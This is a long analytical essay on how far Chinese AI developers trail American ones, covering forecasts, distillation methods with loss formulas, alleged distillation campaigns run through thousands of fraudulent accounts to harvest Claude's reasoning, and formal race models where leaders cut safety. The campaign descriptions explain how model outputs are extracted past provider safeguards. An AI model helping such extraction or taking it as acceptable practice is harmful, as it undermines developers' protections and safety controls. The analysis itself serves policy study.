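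Warnings about China's progress in AI have also accompanied calls for more government spending. Schmidt's 2017 speech argued for more research funding and looser immigration rules. Fortune (2020) noted his investments in AI startups and his large holding in Google's parent company, and said that he and politicians were stoking fears of Chinese dominance. At the time, CNAS was urging the government to spend $25 billion a year on AI research by 2025, while the White House planned to raise non-military spending to $2 billion a year by 2022. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. ChinaFile's *The U.S. May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess* says that competition with China helped to pass the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories.

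Low estimates can also serve the people who make them. Toner, Xiao and Ding wanted Congress to regulate AI, and regulation looked safe if China was years behind. Chinese researchers who stress their shortage of compute may be hoping for more of it, and the moderator in Beijing closed the discussion by asking for more investment in chips for young researchers. After calling the question dangerous, Lin gave his estimate to an audience that plainly wanted a higher one, which makes it more credible than most.

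A forecaster's interests are a reason to check the forecast, but they don't make it wrong. A warning may also fail to come true because people acted on it, so a missed warning is weaker evidence of bad judgment than a missed prediction from someone who wanted nothing done. Schmidt said China would pull ahead if America did not change its ways, and the chip controls and subsidies were large changes. His warnings may have contributed to them, though nobody has measured how much.

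### Which forecasts people remember

The table above can make forecasters look foolish, but it can't show how often forecasters in general are right. It contains forecasts that became famous, often because they were extreme. Someone who wrote in 2017 that the United States would keep a modest lead for the next nine years would have been right but made few headlines.

Some people were sceptical at the time. In July 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) described Ding's view that China's abilities were exaggerated, and contrasted it with the conventional wisdom that China was close to leading the world. Ding was right. In a 2023 interview he also correctly predicted that Beijing would soften its draft rules on generative AI, but he said that open-source methods, which help a technology spread, were not available to Chinese companies. Within about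 two years, Chinese companies were leading in open-weight models.

The unresolved forecasts will be just as easy to misjudge. If a Chinese company leads the world in 2030, people will probably remember Yao's optimism and say Lin was wrong. But an event with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five, so that result would be only weak evidence against him. Distinguishing a good forecaster from a lucky one requires many dated forecasts with probabilities, and hardly anyone has made them in nine years of argument about China and AI.

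## How Chinese developers follow the frontier

China's lag is shorter than its shortage of compute would suggest, and one likely reason is that following takes fewer resources than leading. Imitation-based progress draws on what a leader has already shown, published, released or let others query. Distillation has caused the most anger in Washington, but Chinese developers also learn from demonstrations, papers, open weights and people who change jobs, and sometimes from theft.

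### Demonstrations, papers, weights and people

The easiest thing to copy is the knowledge that a result is possible. Suppose a laboratory has ten possible methods and knows that exactly one works. If it tries them in random order, it will need 5.5 attempts on average to find the right one. A hint that rules out five of the methods cuts the average to three. A laboratory trying to be first has no hint and can't be sure that any of the ten will work, so it may give up too early.

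When OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed rivals that such a model could be built. It said that it had used reinforcement learning but published no paper on the method. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, says that o1 inspired R1. He had spent months arguing with people who thought o1 must depend on something more elaborate, such as a search through many possible lines of reasoning. DeepSeek got similar results from more or less pure reinforcement learning and published its method, which showed everyone else that the simple approach was enough.

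Published research provides more detail. Every developer could use Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, and OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws showed how to predict the benefit of a larger training run. Epoch AI points out that both of these advances, as well as reasoning models, came from organisations with plenty of compute. American companies now publish much less about their best models, so Chinese developers can learn less this way.

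Open weights let a follower inspect a finished model and continue training it. The Beijing company 01.AI based its 2023 Yi models on the architecture of Meta's Llama. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so Chinese developers use open weights mainly to learn from one another. Moonshot, for example, built Kimi K2 on much the same architecture as DeepSeek's V3.

People who change jobs bring knowledge of what failed, which papers usually omit. Yao Shunyu, for example, went from OpenAI to Tencent. But most Chinese researchers at American institutions stay there, which limits how much Chinese developers can learn this way.

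A follower can steal technology that the leader keeps secret. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI computing systems while he was setting up a business in China. Designs like these could help a company run its chips better, but they wouldn't give it a trained model. The main American accusations against Chinese developers in 2026 concern their use of models' answers and do not allege that anyone stole a frontier model's weights.

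### How distillation works

Distillation started as a way to make models smaller. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, all at Google, described how to train a small "student" network to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" gives to every possible answer. In a language model, the possible answers are the tokens that could come next. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), the student's loss at that point in the text is

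L(full) = Σ p(v) × log [p(v) / q(v)],

where Σ means adding up over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring it down.

A company that queries a closed model usually receives only text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert writes that what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data. It typically goes like this:

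1. The developer collects or writes prompts in the areas where its model is weak.
2. The teacher answers them, if possible with its reasoning.
3. A program or another model discards answers that are wrong or badly formatted.
4. The student trains on the remaining answers, learning to predict them one token at a time.

If the teacher wrote token y, the student's loss at that point is

L(text) = −log q(y).

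Suppose the text so far is "The doctor prescribed", and the teacher gives "antibiotics" a probability of 60 percent, "painkillers" 30 percent and "rest" 10 percent. The first method trains the student on all three probabilities at once, while the second trains it only on the word the teacher chose. With enough samples, both methods push the student towards the same probabilities, but the second would need about 900 samples at that point in the text to estimate the 10 percent figure to within about one percentage point. Training on text alone is therefore a much less efficient way to copy a teacher's exact behaviour.

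The first method requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in its simplest form, a shared vocabulary. It suits a company shrinking its own model, or anyone learning from an open-weight one. Text alone is enough to teach a style, a format or a way of tackling a problem. Reasoning transcripts are especially useful because they show how the teacher divided up the problem and caught its mistakes, whereas a final answer of "17" teaches little. Anthropic regards these transcripts as the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

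Neither method gives the student the teacher's training environments, the systems that run them, or knowledge that the prompts don't draw out. Training only to imitate also doesn't directly reward the student for outperforming its teacher, though later reinforcement learning can improve the student further.

Some of what American companies call distillation isn't imitation in this sense. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. A model trained this way learns from its own attempts, using the teacher model's grades. It could in principle become better than the teacher at the task, since checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

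### From copied style to copied reasoning

In 2023 there was good evidence that distillation from text did not work very well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well, imitation closed little or none of the gap between the original model and ChatGPT. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its knowledge. Training on more copied text helped little, while starting with a larger base model helped a lot, so the researchers advised developers to build better base models.

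Chinese companies have since done that. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. A student model that large already has most of the knowledge it needs and mainly has to learn how to use it. Teacher models also now write out long chains of reasoning.

For its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning and another on answers written by R1. On a 2024 American mathematics contest, the first copy solved 47 percent of the problems and the second 73 percent, close to R1's own 80 percent. About 800,000 examples were enough to train the whole family of models distilled from R1. For a fairly small model, in a subject with checkable answers, training on a stronger model's reasoning worked better than reinforcement learning.

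This doesn't overturn the older study. The Qwen model was already good at mathematics, and DeepSeek had to build R1 before anyone could copy it. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that going beyond the current limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### The accusations and the denials

OpenAI complained to a US House committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, as TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced some of the activity to individual DeepSeek researchers and that other records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September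 2026) names seven companies and gives much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
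| Z.ai | Not accused | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | No figure | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure | |

These totals don't measure training data, because Alibaba also used Claude to help write its internal software, and most of Z.ai's exchanges went into cleaning up answers it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. Outsiders can't check the attributions, because Anthropic published descriptions and totals but not the account records. There is also reason for caution because Anthropic competes with these companies and uses distillation to argue for tighter export controls, though it gave enough detail that a wholly false charge would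 be risky.

The US government took up the issue in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, circulated a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes his July statement that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, but he did not publish that information.

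Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on the 15th, and joked that his company had trained a frontier model in a record 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who called the charge "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Xian's dates are good evidence against the idea that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable. They are weaker evidence against what Kratsios wrote, because Fable first reached the public in June and a developer can add a new teacher model's answers near the end of post-training.

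Anthropic's September report doesn't support the specific charge about Fable either. According to the report, only one of its distillation cases involved a model of Fable's class, and the only company it describes as targeting Fable, Z.ai, gave up. The customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went mostly to Claude Opus. So the public evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude is fairly strong, but the claim that it trained K3 on Fable still depends on Kratsios's assertion.

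Other evidence about K3 is less useful than it first seemed. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to the Russian outlet The Insider. But a model can pick up another model's name from web text in its training data. In December 2023, xAI's Grok refused a request, citing OpenAI's policies, and an xAI engineer blamed ChatGPT text in the training data. And if Moonshot was passing requests to Claude that summer, some of the answers attributed to K3 may have come from Claude itself, a problem that tests on the published weights avoid.

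The requests OpenAI has reported came too late to explain K3. In a September post, OpenAI linked a core part of a campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July, a week after K3's launch, with 16,000 requests that may not have succeeded. Moonshot had denied in July that K3 was a product of distillation.

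On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They described billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

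The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that knowing about the campaigns is not the same as directing them. None of the six companies commented. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and Beijing said that many AI companies use distillation, according to The Korea Times. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Beijing has also threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses the allegations to contain China.

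DeepSeek had already answered the charge about R1 in September 2025, in material accompanying the R1 paper in *Nature*. It said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The American and Chinese accounts therefore conflict mainly over intent and scale.

### How much distillation explains

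Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese developers have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the chip controls and distillation. It cites Chinese sources on distillation, including a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut that spares companies from building their own data pipelines. The companies' behaviour also suggests that they value it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But distillation could be valuable to these companies without being the main reason their models are good, and Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

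Kimi K3's uneven skills are indirect evidence of distillation. K3 came close to the best American models on general and programming tests but did far worse at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a set of copied Claude answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. The British and American institutes had switched those safeguards off for their tests, so they measured abilities that a distiller would have had little access to.

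The Decoder's explanation fits the hacking results, but K3 was also far behind on research-level mathematics, which Anthropic has no comparable reason to block. A simpler explanation is that K3 does worst on the hardest tasks of any kind. The Decoder's explanation also conflicts with Anthropic's research, which found that distilled reasoning can raise a model's hacking ability even when the copied exchanges contain little about hacking. If Anthropic is right, heavy distillation should have narrowed the hacking gap too.

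A cut-off would be a better test, and a partial one took place in the autumn. On 12 October Anthropic said that new safeguards had reduced the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly turned to OpenAI instead. The Information reported that the two companies relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. The report depends on anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published technical evidence for it.

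If the report is accurate, it supports both sides. The two companies valued a strong teacher enough to replace Claude almost immediately, yet K3.1 Pro still scored 11 points below Astra on the Intelligence Index. It would also mean the autumn did not show what happens when Chinese developers lose access to every American teacher. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is now struggling with hidden reasoning, and the delay of Z.ai's flagship suggests that Z.ai is too, but a shortage of chips at both companies could also explain their difficulties.

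The strongest argument against a dominant role for distillation is that it leaves so much work to the developer of the student model. Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. If each of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens, or about 0.3 percent of the pre-training data. Exchanges with agents can be much longer, but even ten times as much text would be a small addition. For post-training, however, 23 million exchanges is a large amount of data, nearly 30 times as many examples as DeepSeek needed for its distilled models.

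Reinforcement learning also makes up a growing share of post-training, and Lambert argues in Interconnects that developers cannot simply distil training environments, the infrastructure to run them at scale or the algorithms that combine them. He thinks Chinese companies' quicker releases matter most, because these companies can keep improving a model during the months that American companies spend on testing. If he is right, earlier releases explain part of what looks like copying.

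*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) makes a similar case, describing frontier models' outputs as a very good way to start training a model to reason, but far from the main source of Chinese progress. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a post on the investor's blog Interconnected, predicts that permanently losing access to distillation would cause only a temporary setback, and that independent startups would suffer more than large companies with their own data.

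Chinese developers could also replace some of their American teacher models with open-weight ones. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects the best open-weight models to reduce the need for Claude or GPT. Another advantage is that developers can see these models' full output probabilities. But the best open-weight models are Chinese and months behind the best American models, so a developer that used only them would have no teacher for the newest abilities.

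The agencies' word "core" therefore seems too strong, at least for the leading companies, and the sceptics may be too relaxed about the startups. ChinaTalk's estimate that China's lag would roughly double without American work to follow gives a rough upper limit on the time distillation saves. The estimate covers every channel, including published papers and the knowledge of what is possible, so distillation alone probably saves less than six months. A saving of a few months, mostly in post-training, would fit the evidence, but nobody outside these companies has the data to measure it.

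### What others have copied from China

Developers outside China have also adopted some Chinese work. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model in May 2024. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text as they generate more. To avoid repeating calculations, they store two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. In a long conversation, this store can fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method compresses the keys and values into one much shorter list, from which the model recovers what it needs. With this and other changes, V2 needed 93 percent less memory for the store than DeepSeek's previous model and could generate text more than five times as fast. Moonshot adopted the method for Kimi K2, and the French company Mistral used it for Mistral Large 3.

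DeepSeek's other widely used invention is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it published in February 2024. The standard method of reinforcement learning for language models, developed at OpenAI, trained a second network to predict how well the model should do on each task, so that the program could tell a good attempt from a lucky one. GRPO drops the second network and compares several attempts at the same task:

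advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures slightly less likely. Without the second network, training needs much less memory, which helps a developer that is short of chips. Mistral used a version of GRPO for its first reasoning model, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used it for its open models.

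These were real inventions, but they made existing approaches cheaper rather than opening up a new one. Brundage mentioned a Berkeley replication, days after R1's release, in which the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. It's also hard to know how much the leading American companies have borrowed, because they don't publish their designs.

Ideas have sometimes moved in both directions between the US and China. The American researcher Keller Jordan published Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights, in late 2024. Moonshot worked out how to use it on large models and published what it had learned. It reported in early 2025 that Muon roughly halved the compute needed for a given result.

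American developers follow one another too. After OpenAI previewed o1, Google took three months to release an experimental reasoning model and Anthropic took five to release its own, so DeepSeek's four months were about normal for the industry. American developers have also trained on other companies' outputs. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model itself but began fine-tuning it on answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sequoia notes that this was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals from using their models' answers this way. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have originally come from Claude.

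DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was more critical of Chinese imitation than most outsiders. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that people often put China one or two years behind, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. Unless that changed, he said, China would always be a follower. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones, with weaker model designs and training methods accounting for one doubling and less efficient use of data for the other. He said multi-head latent attention began with one young researcher's curiosity, which DeepSeek backed with a team and several months of work.

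Six months later, DeepSeek showed with R1 that it could quickly reproduce an American breakthrough and explain it better than its inventors had. Liang had wanted to originate breakthroughs, which is harder, and no Chinese developer has yet introduced a way of improving language models that changed the field as much as o1 did.

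## What catch-up does to models of a race

Most formal models of an AI race describe rivals who work separately, but Chinese developers keep learning from what American developers release. A follower that copies the leader can stay close but has trouble overtaking it, because there is less left to copy as the follower catches up. The follower also slows down if the leader does.

### Cutting safety to win

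In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

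A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than risk-taking.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the best team leads the next by Δ. The second team can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. Winning is then worth almost s − Δ to the second team, where s is the leader's safety level, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to fight if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to

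s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60 percent risk of disaster. If its lead doubles, the risk falls to 20 percent.

The formulas also show what happens with more teams or more information. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
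|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger mainly because it shrinks the winner's lead. The average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so when μ is 2, it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

Information is dangerous because teams can use it to work out when cutting safety is worthwhile. A team that knows nothing has to weigh a slightly better chance of winning against a higher risk of disaster if it would have won anyway. With two teams and μ = 2, cutting safety isn't worthwhile for such a team. A leader that knows a rival is just behind has a definite reason to hurry.

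Neither result holds in every case. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Less enmity always makes the race safer. Halving it in the two-team race with full information cuts the risk from 42 to 23 percent.

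The model helps show why a team with a lead can take more safety precautions and still win, but it leaves out change over time. Chance fixes each team's capability before the race starts, so the second team can't learn from the leader and can overtake only by taking more risk.

### How distance changes effort

Economists have studied races in which rivals adjust their efforts as the gap changes. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap narrows. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), which they wrote with Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, added copying. In that paper's model, a company that is behind has to catch up before it can take the lead.

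Each company works harder when the next step is worth more to it. Suppose two companies that are level earn 10 each because they undercut each other's prices, while a company one step ahead would earn 50 and its rival nothing. A level company gains 40 by moving ahead, but a company that is behind gains only 10 by catching up, so the companies do the most research when they are level. If level companies competed less and earned 30 each, catching up would be worth 30 and pulling ahead only 20.

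In this model, a little copying nearly always speeds up progress because it brings rivals level more often, but a lot slows progress because a company that pulls ahead soon loses its advantage. Chinese imitation could therefore make American companies race harder or give them less reason to race.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines the extreme case in which copying is complete and immediate. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. With three competing laboratories, this period lasts 18 months. If each laboratory published every finding at once, none could get ahead, and the period would last 69 months, the same as if they chose their pace jointly. The numbers are illustrative and partly borrowed from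 a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Real copying takes months, so much of the reward for being first remains.

Competition among American companies may also affect their pace more than China does. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic led its nearest rival by one point in July 2026. In Gan's example, which has no foreign rival, each laboratory puts 11 percent of its compute into research when there are two laboratories, 50 percent when there are three, and the maximum of 95 percent when there are four. American companies would probably race hard even if China had no AI industry.

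### Four assumptions that the record tests

The AI record since 2023 fits some of the usual assumptions better than others.

| Assumption | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Rivals make progress independently | False for China, whose developers learn from American demonstrations, papers and model outputs |
| Rivals are nearly equal | Roughly true among the leading American companies, but much less so between the two countries |
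| Rivals know one another's positions | Largely true of released models, but not of models that companies keep to themselves |
| Only the first to finish wins a prize | False for commercial AI so far, since followers find many customers |

The last assumption is the hardest to judge, because nobody knows whether some future model will give its owner a decisive advantage. Gan replaces the single prize with a contest in which an early start improves a laboratory's odds:

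odds against one rival = e^(0.075 × months ahead).

A 12-month lead gives odds of 2.5 to 1, and a seven-month lead gives about 1.7 to 1, or a 63 percent chance of winning. But the 0.075 is an assumed value, which Gan chose so that three competing laboratories would put half their compute into research.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for speed when the resulting lead disappears within months. He is right that rivals soon match any particular capability. But the seven-month average lag in Epoch AI's record shows that a country can stay ahead for years even if each advance gives it an advantage for only a few months. Abiri's argument therefore works well against a policy that relies on keeping one breakthrough, but less well against one that relies on always having the newest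 model.

### An equation for the follower

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that a lagging economy adopts technology faster the further it is behind and the better educated its people are. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies much the same idea to AI and adds the follower's own research. If L is the leader's capability and F the follower's, the follower's speed is

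dF/dt = a + k(L − F).

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, and k measures how quickly it closes the gap by learning from the leader. If the leader gains g points a year, the gap G = L − F changes at the rate

dG/dt = g − a − kG.

A wider gap gives the follower more to copy, so it speeds up. A narrower gap leaves less to copy, so it slows down. The gap settles where the two sides move at the same speed:

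G = (g − a) / k.

Epoch AI measured a gain of 14 points a year for the leading models on its capabilities index. With a lag of seven months, the gap would be 14 × 7/12, or 8.2 points. If the follower could gain 4 points a year by itself, it would have to get the other 10 from following to keep up, so k would be 10/8.2, or about 1.22 a year. Learning from the leader would then close about a tenth of the gap each month.

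If the leader stops, the gap reaches zero after

ln(1 + kG/a) / k years,

which is about 12 months here. An independent follower that moved at 14 points a year throughout would need only seven. The follower that learns gains 5.2 points in the first six months and takes about six more to gain the last 2.9, because there is less and less to copy.

If the leader only halves its speed, to 7 points a year, the gap between it and the follower that learns from it shrinks towards about 2.5 points but never closes. An independent follower would pass the leader after 14 months. In general, the follower that learns overtakes only if its own research advances faster than the leader does.

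A leader that slows down still loses some of its protection. Once the gap has shrunk to 2.5 points, the follower would catch up in only five and a half months if the leader stopped completely.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader cuts safety when the second team is close, and copying keeps the second team close. But if the second team is close mainly because it copies, the model exaggerates the danger of being overtaken. A rival seven months behind is a greater threat if it does its own research than if it depends on following the leader.

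### How fast China would move alone

The answer depends heavily on a, which nobody has measured. In the following figures, the lag stays at seven months and k changes to match.

| Own research (points a year) | Share of progress from following | Draws level if the leader stops | If the leader halves its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 20 months | Settles 3.8 points behind |
| 2 | 86% | 16 months | Settles 3.4 points behind |
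| 4 | 71% | 12 months | Settles 2.5 points behind |
| 7 | 50% | 10 months | Comes ever closer but never passes |
| 10 | 29% | 8 months | Passes after 21 months |
| 14 | 0% | 7 months | Passes after 14 months |

Gan finds a similar pattern by working in the other direction, starting from the AI Futures Project's suggestion that a follower four to eight months behind would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. For that to be true, between 58 and 94 percent of the follower's progress would have to come from following, depending on the lag. This doesn't independently support the 12 months in the table, because Gan assumes that figure.

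ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag would about double without American work to follow, which gives a rough lower limit for *a*. A developer that is 14 months behind without help would take about 14 months to reach today's frontier by itself. Chinese developers are already closer than that, so they should need no more than 14 months. This means *a* is at least about 3 points a year.

But ChinaTalk's estimate doesn't fit the equation perfectly. If k fell to zero and a stayed below g, the follower would fall further behind every year instead of settling at twice the old lag. The lag would level off only if the follower's own research eventually became as fast as the leader's, perhaps because compute was growing in both countries. A steady lag alone therefore doesn't prove that the follower is copying, since two independent rivals whose compute grows at the same rate could also stay a fixed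 number of months apart.

The equation also fits the record before 2025 poorly if a and k stay the same. The frontier was then gaining only 6 points a year, so the equation predicts a lag of about three months, but the lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024. At 6 points a year, 14 months is a gap of 7 points. With a = 4, that gap implies k = 0.29, less than a quarter of the later value. Chinese developers must have become better at following, better at their own research, or both. Companies founded after ChatGPT, larger investments and the spread of reasoning methods could all have contributed.

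The starting lag also matters. Epoch AI scored Kimi K3 at 157.3 in July 2026, when the best public American model, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5. That 5.2-point gap is about four and a half months of American progress. With the same a of 4, the follower would catch up in less than eight months. But July was an unusually favourable moment for China.

In the equation, American chip controls mainly slow the follower's own research, while secrecy and measures against distillation mainly reduce k. In Gan's version, a follower that would normally need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing needs 13.5 if its own research is a quarter slower, and 14.9 if it learns from the leader at half the rate. Gan doesn't estimate how hard it would be to achieve either effect.

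### Where the equation breaks down

The equation treats L as a single number, but the leader may have a better model that only its own staff can use. If the leader gains 14 points a year and holds each model back for three months, its true lead is 3.5 points larger than its public lead. The follower also learns less from a hidden model because it can't query or test it. A leader could also appear to have stopped while continuing in private.

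Secrecy can make restraint harder. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms agree to go slowly but can see each other's models only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks the agreement build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so cheating becomes more attractive. Gan reports that Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reached a similar result with two firms. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance makes a race safer, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once and can't agree to hold back. Knowing each other's positions can help rivals slow down together when they can watch and respond.

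A leader may speed up as its models do more of its AI research. Suppose g doubles to 28 points a year while the follower's a and k stay the same. The gap grows from 8.2 to 19.6 points, though the lag rises only from 7 to 8.4 months. If the leader then stopped, the follower would need 19 months to catch up, instead of 12. But published models can help the follower's researchers too. If the follower's own research also doubled in speed, the lag would stay at 7 months and the catch-up time at 12 months.

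Being overtaken for a while might also matter less than it seems. Gan works through a case in which the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower continues and overtakes the leader's frozen model. The leader still reaches the final level of capability first, less than four months after it restarts, because its compute has kept growing and, at equal capability, its research runs more than seven times as fast as the follower's. The temporary lead would still matter if the follower could use it to do serious damage.

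A follower that stole the weights of the leader's newest model would close the gap at once. If the leader kept moving at 14 points a year and nothing else changed, it would regain half of its old lead in about seven months, because the stolen model would not improve by itself. If the leader had stopped, the follower would be ahead as soon as it made any improvement of its own. The follower might also use the stolen model to speed up its research, which would make the leader's loss more lasting, but it would still need enough chips to run the model for thousands of research tasks at once.

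China might speed up its own progress by putting more of its chips into one project. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's advanced compute, while OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent and Google about 15 percent. The group imagines a national Chinese project with 10 percent, which could catch up or even take the lead if American compute stayed scattered. By the Institute for Progress's formula, ten times as much compute equals about 11 months of progress, more than China's usual lag. But China's leading companies are still separate, and a combined project would need time to turn its chips into better models.

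Growing compute could raise *a* without any such project. Gan considers a pause in which both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. It would need 8.6 months if it waited a year before resuming, and 5.7 if it waited two. The gap between the models would look the same throughout the pause. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would need only 4.4 months if it resumed at the start.

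The follower can also change how it divides its effort. If American companies stopped releasing new models, Chinese engineers who now study those models could turn to original research, and *a* would rise. Chinese investors might instead spend less without new American models to match. Competitors' behaviour under pressure is hard to predict from theory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to less safe development, so a follower that loses its source of ideas might cut precautions to catch up.

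### Why copying gets harder

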